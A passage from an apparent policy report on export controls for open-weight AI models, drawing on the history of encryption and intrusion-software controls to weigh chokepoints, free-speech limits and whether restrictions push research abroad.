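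The timing of a report also affects how much it restricts publication. The email notices that replaced licenses for published encryption source code did not let the government delay publication. If researchers had to report model weights 30 days before release and officials could object during that time, the report would work much like an application for permission.

### Where controls on open models could still act

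Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, but Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work if they act at the right chokepoints. The government could restrict weights before publication, limit the chips used to train and run models, or pressure websites that host the files.

BIS could also narrow the publication exclusion, as it has already done for some encryption software and for files posted online that are ready for use in gun-making machines. A control on weights could follow the gun-file example, since a computer can run a weights file directly. However, it would affect far more people and would invite a First Amendment challenge.

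Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users were, which would end open access. It also doubts that the controls would do much about foreign risks. The argument for controls is that a single release can give a dangerous capability to every hostile government and criminal group at once. This seems to justify restricting a model if tests show that it adds a serious danger, but not restricting all open models.

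In 2026, much of the dispute in Washington was about Chinese models entering the country. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and one proposal would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organizations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

### Do limits push research abroad or into secrecy?

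Supporters of open models argue that American limits would drive users and researchers to foreign developers. The day after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. These releases show that foreign alternatives existed, but they came too soon after the order for the models to have been developed in response to it.

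Earlier export controls provide some evidence about how researchers respond to restrictions. Bernstein and Junger challenged them in court. Supporters of the encryption program PGP used the exemption for printed matter. In 1997 PGP's American publisher printed the source code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the software legally. The controls delayed PGP's spread and wasted a good deal of effort, but they did not keep it in the United States.

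Others withdrew, including Hewlett-Packard. In 2015, during the dispute over intrusion software, it stopped sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because it found Japan's version of the control too difficult to comply with. Such contests reward researchers for reporting flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

These cases became known because someone sued, found a way around the rules or canceled a public event. A researcher who drops a project or decides not to invite a foreign colleague usually leaves no record. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of researchers who resisted the controls rather than giving up.
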